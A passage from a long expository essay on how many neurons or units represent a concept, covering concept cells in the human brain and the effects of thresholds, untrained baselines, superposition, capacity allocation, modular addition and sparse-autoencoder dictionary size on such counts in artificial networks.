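| Threshold of five, without half of the unresponsive units | 0.9% | 9 million |

The last row allows for the possibility that some silent neurons are not involved in recognizing objects. Waydo and colleagues considered their estimate an upper bound, partly because electrodes miss quiet neurons. In the rat hippocampus, a bundle of four wires has 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five on an electrode. Later accounts often give a smaller number. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) cites Waydo's paper for an estimate of under a million neurons per concept, and Discover (2009) reported about a million. *When shared concept cells support associations* uses 0.23%, which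 would be 2.3 million.

In one check, the model also predicted too many responsive units. At 0.54%, it predicted an average of 15.9 per session, but the actual average was 7.9. Its prediction for the number of pictures that produced a response was close, at 17.9 compared with an actual 16.4. So fewer units responded than the model predicted, and each responded to more pictures on average.

In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) explain this by dropping the assumption that all neurons are alike. Using a later and larger set of recordings, they found that a model with two groups of neurons fits the hippocampus well. In this model, 7% of the neurons each respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 93% each respond to only 0.1%.

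Suppose a team records 1,000 such neurons and shows 100 pictures. About 65 of the 70 neurons in the small group would respond, but only 89 of the other 930 would. More than 40% of the responsive neurons would come from a group that makes up 7% of the total. Anyone who described a typical neuron from the responsive ones alone would make it sound much less selective than it is.

Magyar and Collins also distinguish the number of neurons that respond to a picture from the number that represent a concept. A photograph of Aniston may remind the patient of *Friends*, of Brad Pitt or of an evening in front of the television. They put the relation as

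$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\text{concepts active at once} \times \text{concepts per neuron}}{\text{total number of concepts}}$$

where sparsity is the fraction of pictures to which a neuron responds. If someone has 100,000 concepts and a neuron responds to 0.1% of pictures, the two numbers on top must multiply to 100. The neuron might represent 100 concepts, with one active at a time, or ten concepts, with ten active at a time. In the latter case only about a tenth of the neurons that respond to Aniston's photograph represent Aniston herself.

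### Does a neuron represent everything it responds to?

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers used a similar distinction to defend grandmother cells in a 2009 article, *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*. He allows many neurons to represent the same concept and a neuron to respond to things it doesn't represent. In a classic model of how people read, the unit for "time" also becomes partly active when the input is "dime", because three of the four letters match. A researcher recording from the unit would see responses to both words, but in the model it represents only "time".

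The recordings can fit Bowers's view, but it implies that far fewer neurons represent an object than respond to it. If a billion neurons were divided equally among 10,000 to 30,000 objects, with no neuron representing more than one, each object would get between 33,000 and 100,000. Waydo and colleagues estimate that about 5 million respond to a given object, so around 98% or more of the neurons that respond to Aniston would represent something else.

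David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had too narrow a view of distributed codes, which can also contain highly selective neurons. They also argued that his theory has trouble specifying what a neuron means. If a neuron responds to both Aniston and Kudrow, something has to determine whether it represents Aniston, Kudrow or *Friends*. In the reading model, the programmer decides this by labeling the unit, but nobody labels neurons in the hippocampus. *The Value of Failure in Science* adds that showing that grandmother cells are possible is not enough reason to accept them. *An extension of the localist representation theory* supports Bowers and points to neurons that respond to a person's picture, written name and spoken name. One example is a neuron for Oprah Winfrey that also responded, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

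Plaut and McClelland have the stronger argument, at least for counting the neurons that encode a concept. A rule that assigns each neuron to one concept and ignores its other responses needs an independent way to tell which responses to ignore, and Bowers doesn't provide one that works on recordings.

Researchers also disagree about whether these neurons represent people at all. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the neurons encode identity through the visual features of faces. If so, a neuron that seems to be for one actor may respond to anyone with a similar face, and the number of neurons for that actor would depend partly on how common the face is. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) argue, however, that neurons in this region mostly do not encode such features.

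Some definitions of sparseness use no threshold, and they can give very different numbers. One common measure divides the square of a neuron's average response by the average of its squared responses. If a neuron fires 20 spikes at one picture and one spike at each of 99 others, its average response is 1.19 and its average squared response is 4.99, so its sparseness is 1.19²/4.99, or 28%. With a threshold of five spikes, the same neuron responds to 1% of the pictures. Magyar and Collins note that the measure without a threshold often gives 30% to 40% for recorded neurons, and argue that it can mostly reflect variation among weak responses.

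*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* used another criterion. It trained a model to predict which of five broad categories a picture belonged to from the activity of hippocampal neurons, and counted a neuron if the model gave it any weight. On average, 72% to 80% of neurons contributed to each category while patients viewed the first picture. A broad category should involve more neurons than one actress does, but that can't explain the whole gap between 0.5% and 75%. The criterion also matters, because a neuron with a slight preference helps a decoder but doesn't come near five standard deviations.

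### Family, researchers and celebrities

Viskontas, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2009) found that neurons in patients' medial temporal lobes were most likely to respond to personally relevant pictures, which showed the patients themselves, their families or the researchers who visited them. Pictures of celebrities were the next most likely to get a response, followed by pictures of strangers. Rey and colleagues infer that more neurons encode a stimulus when it is more relevant to the person.

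Researchers adjust the screening pictures to each patient's interests and background, which makes them more likely to find a response. This inflates the total number of responsive neurons, and Waydo and colleagues gave this as another reason to treat their estimate as an upper bound. But the choice of pictures doesn't explain the difference between responses to a daughter and a stranger when the same neurons are tested with both. A higher response rate to the daughter means that more of the recorded neurons passed the threshold for her picture.

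More neurons may respond to a picture of a person's daughter than to a picture of a stranger, even if no more neurons represent the daughter. A familiar face may produce a stronger response in the same neurons, so that more of them cross a fixed threshold, as seemed to happen in the touch cortex of Blake and Spingath's monkeys. A daughter also brings more to mind than a stranger does. If her picture activates ten related concepts and the stranger's activates two, five times as many neurons will respond to her picture, even if each concept has the same number of neurons. Some neurons in the hippocampus respond to familiarity itself, and these would add to the count for every relative.

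Whichever explanation is right, the result concerns salience more than ability. Pictures of the researchers were more likely to get a response than pictures of celebrities, even though the patients had known the researchers for only a few days and had known of some celebrities for years. Rey and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton a month before their wedding, in a patient who did not especially care about the royal family. They suggest that news coverage had made the couple relevant and that the group of neurons encoding them may have shrunk afterward, but nobody recorded from the patient at another time to check.

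### Network Dissection

Some artificial networks have true grandmother cells because their designers put them there. An image classifier usually ends with exactly one unit for each class, whether the network recognizes that class well or badly. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) compare these units to concept cells.

In the layers before that, researchers have to search. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the most influential procedure in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled a set of images in which people had marked the areas showing each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors. In an image network, a unit applies the same filter at every position, so its output is a map of where in the picture it is active. The procedure goes as follows:

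1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. In each image, mark the area where the unit is above that level.
3. For each concept, add up the area that is both active and marked with the concept, over all images, and divide it by the area that is either active or marked.
4. Assign the unit to the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

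Suppose the images contain 100 million pixels. A unit is then active on 500,000 of them. If airplanes cover 600,000 pixels and 100,000 of those are in the active area, the combined area is 1 million pixels and the score is 0.10, so the unit is an airplane detector.

In this example, the rule makes it impossible to find detectors for some concepts. If sky covers 20 million pixels, even a unit that is active only on sky can't score more than 500,000 out of 20 million, or 0.025. If doorknobs cover 10,000 pixels, even a unit that is active on every doorknob can't score more than 10,000 out of 500,000, or 0.02. Only concepts that cover between 20,000 and 12.5 million pixels can have detectors. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a later version of the method that uses the top 1% of positions instead of 0.5%. This doubles the best possible score for sky to 0.05, so sky can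 have detectors without any change to the network.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off of 0.04 changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the networks in roughly the same order. This is enough for their purpose of comparing networks, but it doesn't show that concepts within one network stay in the same order. A lower cut-off could add many detectors for a large, loosely defined concept and few for a compact one.

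The count also depends on the list of concepts. The search assigns each unit to the concept it matches best, so a longer list can only increase the total number of detectors, while the count for any concept already on the list can only stay the same or fall. A unit that scores 0.05 for "airplane" counts as an airplane detector, but if someone adds "wing" to the list and the unit scores 0.08 for that, it becomes a wing detector. The 37 airplane units in ResNet might become 20 airplane units and 17 wing units. Feucht and Bau describe a similar problem with language models. A small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Someone who searches both models for neurons that respond to capitals in general could find fewer in the larger model, even though it distinguishes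 more kinds of capitalized text.

Bau and colleagues also rotated a layer's activations at random, which made each new unit a mixture of the old ones but preserved the layer's information. Most of the detectors disappeared. The researchers took this as evidence that individual units have a special role, since random mixtures are much harder to interpret. The result also means that two layers with identical information can have very different detector counts, which supports Freiesleben's view that a network may learn human concepts without storing them in single units.

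The search for concept cells inspired researchers to look for similar neurons in the image-and-text model CLIP, where they found one for Spider-Man. Feucht thinks the comparison is a little odd, because CLIP is trained to match pictures with words. She also notes that Gabriel Kreiman, who worked on the original study of concept cells, has since come to doubt that line of work.

### Units that need no training

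Researchers can repeat a count on an untrained copy of an artificial network, which they can't do with a brain. If the count hardly changes, it can't be evidence of what the network learned.

Research on number is the clearest case. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) took a network trained to name objects and showed it pictures of up to 30 dots. They called a unit number-selective if its activity depended on how many dots there were but not on their size or arrangement. Nearly a tenth of the units in the last layer they examined qualified. Each responded most strongly to a particular number, much like neurons found in monkeys. The network had never learned to count, so they concluded that a sense of number arises from learning to see.

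Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) then found number-selective units in a network with random weights. In its earlier layers, some units happen to become more active as the number of dots increases, and others become less active. A later unit adds up a random selection of these, and the sum sometimes peaks at an intermediate number. No learning is necessary, so the units in the trained network are poor evidence that learning to see objects produces a sense of number.

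The units do carry information about number, though. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of the number-selective units in the random network, and it could tell which of two pictures had more dots. This doesn't show that a network relies on such units. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2024 study, removed the units that contributed least to matching behavior, examined those that remained, and found that number detectors were not critical to how the whole population of units represents number.

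Sparse autoencoders face the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. To judge whether a latent was interpretable, they had a language model describe the texts that activate it and tested how well the description predicted its activity on other texts. Latents from the trained and random models got similar scores.

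This can happen because activations in a random network, as in the randomized BERT, still depend on the input. An autoencoder can find a latent for the word "tax" in activations that encode little more than the word itself, and a language model can easily describe that latent. The number of interpretable latents therefore doesn't show how much a model has learned. But the result doesn't imply that latents in trained models are meaningless. A latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs connects inputs that have little in common on the surface, and random weights would be very unlikely to produce such a latent.

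Other counts pass the test. When Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to an image network with random weights, they found few detectors, and the number grew during training. So learning produced the detectors in their trained networks, even if the exact number depends on the cut-off. Wilam's lists of neurons for Python constructs pass it only in part, since they were partly repeatable in an untrained network but much more repeatable in the trained one.

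Subtracting the count in an untrained network from the count after training doesn't show how many selective units the network learned. A network with 3,200 number-selective units before training and 3,600 after may have kept the 3,200 and gained 400. Because training changes nearly every weight, it may also have lost all 3,200 and gained 3,600 new ones. Following the same units through training would show which happened.

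To compare two concepts, researchers also need to count the latents for each one in an untrained copy of the model with random weights. Suppose the trained model has 600 latents for French and 200 for Vietnamese. If the random copy has 20 for each, something about training the model produced the difference. If the random copy also has three times as many for French, the likely cause is the text used to train the autoencoder, since the random copy hasn't learned either language.

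## How training divides a network's capacity among concepts

Comparing a network with an untrained copy can show that training produced the difference between two concepts' unit counts, but not why one concept ended up with more units. Researchers understand this best in networks small enough to analyze completely. In those networks, the capacity a concept gets depends on how much a little more capacity for it would improve the output. This isn't the same as how important the concept is or how well the network handles it.

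### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to pass a list of numbers through a narrow layer and reproduce it on the other side. Each number stands for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture. It is either zero, meaning that the feature is absent, or a random value between 0 and 1. For an input $x$ with $n$ features and a layer with fewer than $n$ dimensions, the network computes

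$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is an importance that the researchers assign to feature $i$. An error on a feature with an importance of 1 costs ten times as much as the same error on a feature with an importance of 0.1.

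In one experiment, a network had a layer with five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was present in every input, the five most important features each had their own dimension and the network ignored the other 15. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, with some sharing dimensions, beginning with the less important ones.

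Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the first has the value 0.8 and the second is absent. The layer holds 0.8, and the two outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. If the second feature is also present, with a value of 0.5, the layer holds 0.3 and both outputs are wrong. When each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only 1% of inputs. If the layer stored only one feature, it would miss the other in 10% of inputs.

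The share of dimensions defined earlier measures this crowding. If all the directions have length one, it simplifies to

$$D_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \cos^2\theta_{ij}}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between features $i$ and $j$, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. For an opposed pair, the share is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each feature has two neighbors at 72 degrees, which add 0.095 each, and two at 144 degrees, which add 0.655 each. The sum is 2.5, so the share is 2/5. The five features that formed a pentagon were each absent from 90% of inputs. At 80%, Elhage and colleagues got two opposed pairs instead, and the network dropped the least important feature. So that feature gets about 2/5 of a dimension when all five are rare, and nothing when they are more common.

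A small difference in frequency can also have a large effect. With five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, making one more common pushed the others away and gave it more room. Making it rarer reduced its room gradually at first, but once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, they formed two opposed pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature. Features that occur together can also merge. If two features always occur together and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum and discards their difference. A researcher looking for the two concepts would then find one feature for both.

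A feature's share of dimensions also doesn't measure how accurately the network can recover it. Shi and colleagues discuss two features in one dimension. A linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance in each feature unexplained, but a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare enough. A feature with half a dimension can therefore be recovered almost as accurately as one with a whole dimension.

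### Where the next unit goes

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived a general rule for these shares, which they call *capacity*. They assume that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss and that the layer can divide its dimensions among features in any way. If a little more capacity would then reduce the loss more for one feature than for another, moving some from the second to the first would improve the network. So at the lowest possible loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has part of a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than this. It gets one whole dimension, the most it can use, if the last small amount still reduces the loss by more.

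They solved a simple case exactly, for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The capacity of feature $i$ is

$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,I_i/\lambda - 2}{k-3}$$

with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Here $k$ is the kurtosis, which is high for a feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong, and $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The formula holds for a kurtosis above 3. Otherwise each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

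If there are three dimensions, the kurtosis is 11, and five features have importances of 2, 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, then $\lambda$ is 1 and the features get capacities of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first feature is twice as important as the second but gets the same capacity.

A concept like French involves many features, so it can use many units, and the same reasoning applies to how many it gets. As an invented example, suppose a network has 30 units to divide between two concepts. With $n$ units, the first concept contributes $10e^{-n}$ to the loss and the second contributes $e^{-0.1n}$. The first is ten times as important, because with no units it contributes 10 to the loss and the second contributes 1. It is also easier, since each additional unit removes 63% of its remaining loss, compared with about 10% for the second.

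The best division makes the next unit equally valuable for both:

$$10e^{-n_1} = 0.1e^{-0.1 n_2}, \qquad n_1 + n_2 = 30$$

Taking logarithms gives $n_1 - 0.1n_2 = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so $n_1$ is about 6.9 and $n_2$ is about 23.1. Rounded to whole units, the more important concept gets 7 and the less important one gets 23.

The concept with fewer units ranks higher in both capability and salience. The first concept has a remaining loss of 0.009, compared with 0.100 for the second. Removing the first concept's 7 units would increase the loss by about 10, while removing the second concept's 23 units would increase it by 0.9.

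The ranking also depends on how many units there are:

| Units to divide | Important, easy concept | Less important, harder concept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 7 | 23 |
| 60 | 10 | 50 |

Training would allocate all of a small network's capacity to the important concept, but a sixth of a large network's. In both networks, the important concept would have the lower remaining loss.

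If two concepts are equally hard, the more important one gets more units. For example, if the losses were $10e^{-0.1n}$ and $e^{-0.1n}$, the more important concept would get about 27 of the 30 units. So a count can be informative when a researcher has reason to think that two concepts become easier at the same rate as they gain units. It is not obvious that English and French in LLaMA-2 do. English could have a low count because it is important but quickly stops benefiting from more units, or because the model handles it mostly with neurons it also uses for other languages, which Tang and colleagues' rule excludes.

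Training doesn't always find the best division. Elhage and colleagues found that training had trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another, even when the new one had a lower loss. For one set of experiments, they trained 1,000 networks for each setting and kept the best.

### One dimension, many neurons

Scherlis and colleagues note that rotating all the directions together, as in the earlier 45-degree example, leaves every capacity unchanged. A feature with a whole dimension could lie along a single neuron or be spread evenly over 100 neurons, each with a weight of 0.1. Counting neurons would give 1 in the first case and up to 100 in the second.

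In practice, the directions are not entirely free to rotate. Applying a ReLU to each neuron in the narrow layer makes the neurons' own directions special, and features then tend to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues tried this with ten features and five neurons. The best networks they found were arranged as follows:

| How often each feature is present | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each neuron serves one feature |
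| 20% to 50% | Three features have a neuron each, and three more share two neurons |
| 5% to 8% | One neuron separates important features from unimportant ones; each of eight features also uses either three of the other neurons or just one |
| 4% or less | Each of the ten features uses a pair of neurons |

The last arrangement works because five neurons form exactly ten different pairs. Each pair shares one neuron with six of the others. If both neurons in a pair carry equal weight, each feature gets 1/(1 + 6 × 1/4), or 2/5, of a dimension. Each feature uses two neurons, compared with one in the first row, but its share of dimensions is less than half as large. In the third row, some features use more neurons than others, but this difference disappears when all the features become rarer.

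### Sharing a neuron by accident

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows that neurons can end up with several features by chance, not only because the network ran out of room. Making a layer wider therefore may not separate the features.

Before training, a network's weights are random, so some neuron will respond to dogs slightly more than the others. In one toy model, training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while a penalty on activity weakens all weights by the same amount. So large weights grow and small ones shrink to zero, until one neuron represents dogs. If that neuron also started with the strongest response to airplanes, it may end up representing both.

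With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features start out strongest on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, so the expected number of such collisions is $n(n-1)/(2m)$. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five. In roughly half of them, the two features have opposite signs, so they stay distinguishable in the output and both remain on the neuron through training. In the other half, training removes at least one of them from the neuron. This leaves two or three neurons with two features each, even though there are ten times as many neurons as features. Collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. When Lecomte and colleagues trained networks of different widths, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this prediction fairly well.

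A detection rule that requires selectivity would miss the neuron that dogs and airplanes share. Both counts would fall from one to zero because of a random starting point, even though the network represents both concepts as well as before.

The result depends on unusual conditions. No two features were present in the same input, and a commenter on the report predicted that most of the polysemanticity would vanish if features occurred together. One of the researchers replied that unrelated features rarely do so in practice, but agreed that somebody should test the prediction. Language models also aren't normally trained with the penalty on activity.

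Adding neurons can change how many of them serve a single feature without much improving the network. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) varied the number of neurons in networks with 512 features. Up to 512 neurons, larger networks had a lower loss and more single-feature neurons. Beyond that, the loss hardly changed, but the number of single-feature neurons continued to rise.

### The same arithmetic with different counts

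In networks that do *modular addition*, the number of units encoding a concept can vary a lot while ability stays the same. Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the same kind as today's language models, on 30% of all pairs of numbers and worked out how it adds the rest.

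The network places each number on a circle. At *frequency* $k$, the number $a$ sits $ka/113$ of a full turn from the starting point, so the network can add two numbers by adding their angles. Each possible answer $c$ then gets the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which is highest for the correct answer. One frequency alone leaves near ties. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

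There are 56 frequencies to choose from. Five networks that differed only in their random seed used these:

| Network | Frequencies | Number | Loss on new pairs (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.41 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 4 | 2.07 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 3 | 2.10 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 4 | 2.05 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 4 | 2.33 |

The network with five frequencies is no better than the one with three. Counting units that the networks don't use can't explain this. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from a network's output, it did worse than guessing, and when they removed all the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before.

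Changes in training widened the range. Among one-layer networks on the same clock, one trained on 80% of the pairs used only two frequencies. Those trained with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, used five to nine. The three networks with eight or nine were the least accurate, at around 99.6%, while the others got practically everything right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout makes redundancy necessary because any neuron may be switched off.

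The number of neurons per frequency also varies. In the main network, 433 of the 512 neurons each mostly follow a single frequency, an average of 87 for each of the five frequencies. Only 44 follow frequency 14, but removing any one of the five damages the network.

For this task, such differences can't reflect importance. If $a + b = c$ on the clock, then $3a + 3b = 3c$ as well. Multiplying every number by 3 turns one frequency into another without changing the problem, so no frequency is inherently more useful than the others. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on a 23-hour clock, which has 11 frequencies. Every neuron starts out with a random mixture of all 11 and ends up with one. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that each neuron ends up with the frequency that started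 out strongest and best aligned between its input and output weights. A frequency's neuron count is therefore the number of neurons whose random starting weights happened to favor it.

The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its design and learning rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learns every available frequency, which would be 56 on the 113-hour clock. Adding a second hidden layer, or letting the network learn its own input representation, reduces the number to a handful. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, on a 31-hour clock, a network trained with a modified learning rule depended on more frequencies than one trained with the standard rule.

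The number of frequencies is related to the size of the problem and to how confidently the network answers. McCracken and colleagues prove that more frequencies give the right answer a larger lead over the wrong ones. By their formula, six random frequencies on the 113-hour clock have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score. A 1,130-hour clock would need eight for the same chance. But a network still answers correctly when the lead is narrow.

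### Common features get a head start

How often a concept appears in the training data affects how a network represents it, even when the network has capacity to spare. Efficient coding, the neuroscience theory described earlier, predicts that when neurons are limited, more of them will be devoted to common stimuli. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found the same pattern in networks without that limit.

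Researchers showed striped patterns to image classifiers and measured how much each layer's activations changed when the stripes tilted slightly. Like people, the networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. Training on images turned by 45 degrees made networks more sensitive to diagonals, but they kept some extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical, partly because such networks process images on a square grid. The effect of training was clearer for color. When the researchers shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees around the color wheel, the peaks in sensitivity shifted too.

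They attribute this to networks learning common features first. They demonstrated this order with a network that only has to copy its input. The network has enough capacity to do so perfectly, but it learns the components that vary most across images earlier than the rest. As a simplified illustration, suppose that sensitivity to a feature grows as $1 - e^{-rt}$, where $t$ is training time, and that the rate $r$ is 1 for a common feature and 0.1 for a rare one. At time 5, sensitivity is at 99% of its maximum for the common feature and 39% for the rare one. At time 50, it is above 99% for both.

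So a difference between two concepts may exist only because training stopped before the rarer one caught up. Unlike the differences in the marginal-return example, this one would shrink with more training. But Benjamin and colleagues measured how much a layer's activity changes, not how many neurons respond. A layer could become more sensitive to a hue because more neurons respond to it or because the same neurons respond more strongly.

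### How much carries over to language models

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalize from their toy model to real networks, and suspected that shapes like the pentagon were at least partly peculiar to it. This is hard to test, partly because exact shares of dimensions can't be calculated without knowing the features. The toy model's features are known in advance, but those of a trained language model usually aren't, as Shi and colleagues point out.

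Language models also have many polysemantic neurons and some neurons dedicated to one thing. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers stored many features in superposition, while middle layers had dedicated neurons for some high-level features. The number of dedicated neurons a researcher finds therefore depends on which layers they search.

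It is less clear how much of the overlap between different concepts' neurons comes from superposition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) listed the 30% of neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, that were most active for each category of text in several datasets. The lists for favorable and unfavorable film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, while two random lists of that length would overlap by about 30%. But both categories consist of film reviews, so many of the shared neurons may respond to writing about films, or to almost any English text, rather than store two unrelated features.

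A neuron that is active for both a river bank and a savings bank may look polysemantic only because it responds to the word "bank" before the model has distinguished the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that shared word forms account for most of the overlap it measured, and superposition for only a small remainder. Researchers who treat every neuron with two meanings as a sign of a crowded layer will therefore overestimate the crowding.

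The toy model also only stores features, whereas a language model has to compute new ones from them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network able to compute every task needs a wider layer than one that only stores the answers. The number of features a layer can hold also depends on how the model reads them. If a single linear map has to recover every possible combination of features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features. More elaborate methods can work with a width roughly proportional to that number.

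The marginal-return argument doesn't depend on pentagons or any particular way of storing features, so it is more likely to apply to large models. To use it on French and Vietnamese, though, a researcher would need to know how quickly the loss in each language falls as the model devotes more units to that language. The final unit counts show where training stopped on each loss curve, but not how steep the curve is.

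## How a sparse autoencoder decides how many latents a concept gets

The number of latents a concept gets depends on a second round of training. After a language model is trained, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on its activations, using a separate loss and a dictionary size they choose. The loss measures how well the autoencoder reproduces the activations, not how the model later uses them. The number of latents for a concept can therefore change while the model stays the same.

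### What the loss rewards

Given a list of activations $x$ from the model, the autoencoder computes how active each of its $N$ latents is and then adds up their directions to rebuild $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the pattern that activates latent $i$, $d_i$ is the direction it contributes, and $c_i$ and $b$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the average of

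$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

Templeton and colleagues used this loss for Claude 3 Sonnet. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, and the researcher sets its weight, $\lambda$. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could lower the penalty just by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

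The penalty applies only to latents that are active on a given input, so a latent for a rare topic adds no penalty on other texts. Only the size of the dictionary limits the number of specialized latents, and when the dictionary has room for them, they lower the penalty. Suppose that a mention of Alcatraz produces a component of 3 along a direction for San Francisco and a component of 4 along a perpendicular direction for prisons. Two general latents can reproduce this with a penalty of $(3 + 4)\lambda = 7\lambda$, while a single Alcatraz latent that points along the mixture can reproduce it with a penalty of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}\,\lambda = 5\lambda$.

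*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two such directions occur together, a combined latent always has a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Some newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed number of active latents. This also favors combining, because the Alcatraz latent takes up one place instead of two.

The pressure can go the other way when several narrow concepts occur at once. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers families such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members, and a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. If $k$ members are present, giving each its own latent costs $k\lambda$. A single fruit latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the part that distinguishes each member from the others. The single latent is cheaper when

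$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three fruits and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. If the only options were one fruit latent or three, training would produce three when $\lambda$ is 0.3 and one when $\lambda$ is 0.4.

### Feature splitting

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents replace a broad one when the dictionary gets larger. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described this in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. For example, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

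One of the three latents responds mostly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that decode into ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues had not expected the model to distinguish that last kind. The digit latent probably exists because of how the model's input is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Two adjacent digits would form a single token, so the token after a lone digit is never another digit, and the model's predictions reflect this.

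Splitting can reveal distinctions that the model itself makes. In a small dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing raises the probability of words like "denominator". A larger dictionary has a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". But an even larger dictionary has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". That number reflects how many different contexts the word occurs in, and is little evidence of how well the model uses it.

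Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. If they are right, there may be a correct number of latents for base64. But it would be hard to find by tracing how latents split, because the latents in one dictionary can both split and merge in the next.

Templeton and colleagues found the same phenomenon in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through the model and looked at the latents around San Francisco. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were *dead*, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

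| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents | San Francisco latents | Per million live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 | 0.7 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 | 0.9 |

The number of San Francisco latents grew elevenfold, but their share of the live latents hardly changed. This could be a coincidence, because the researchers picked this one topic as an illustration and two of the three counts are tiny.

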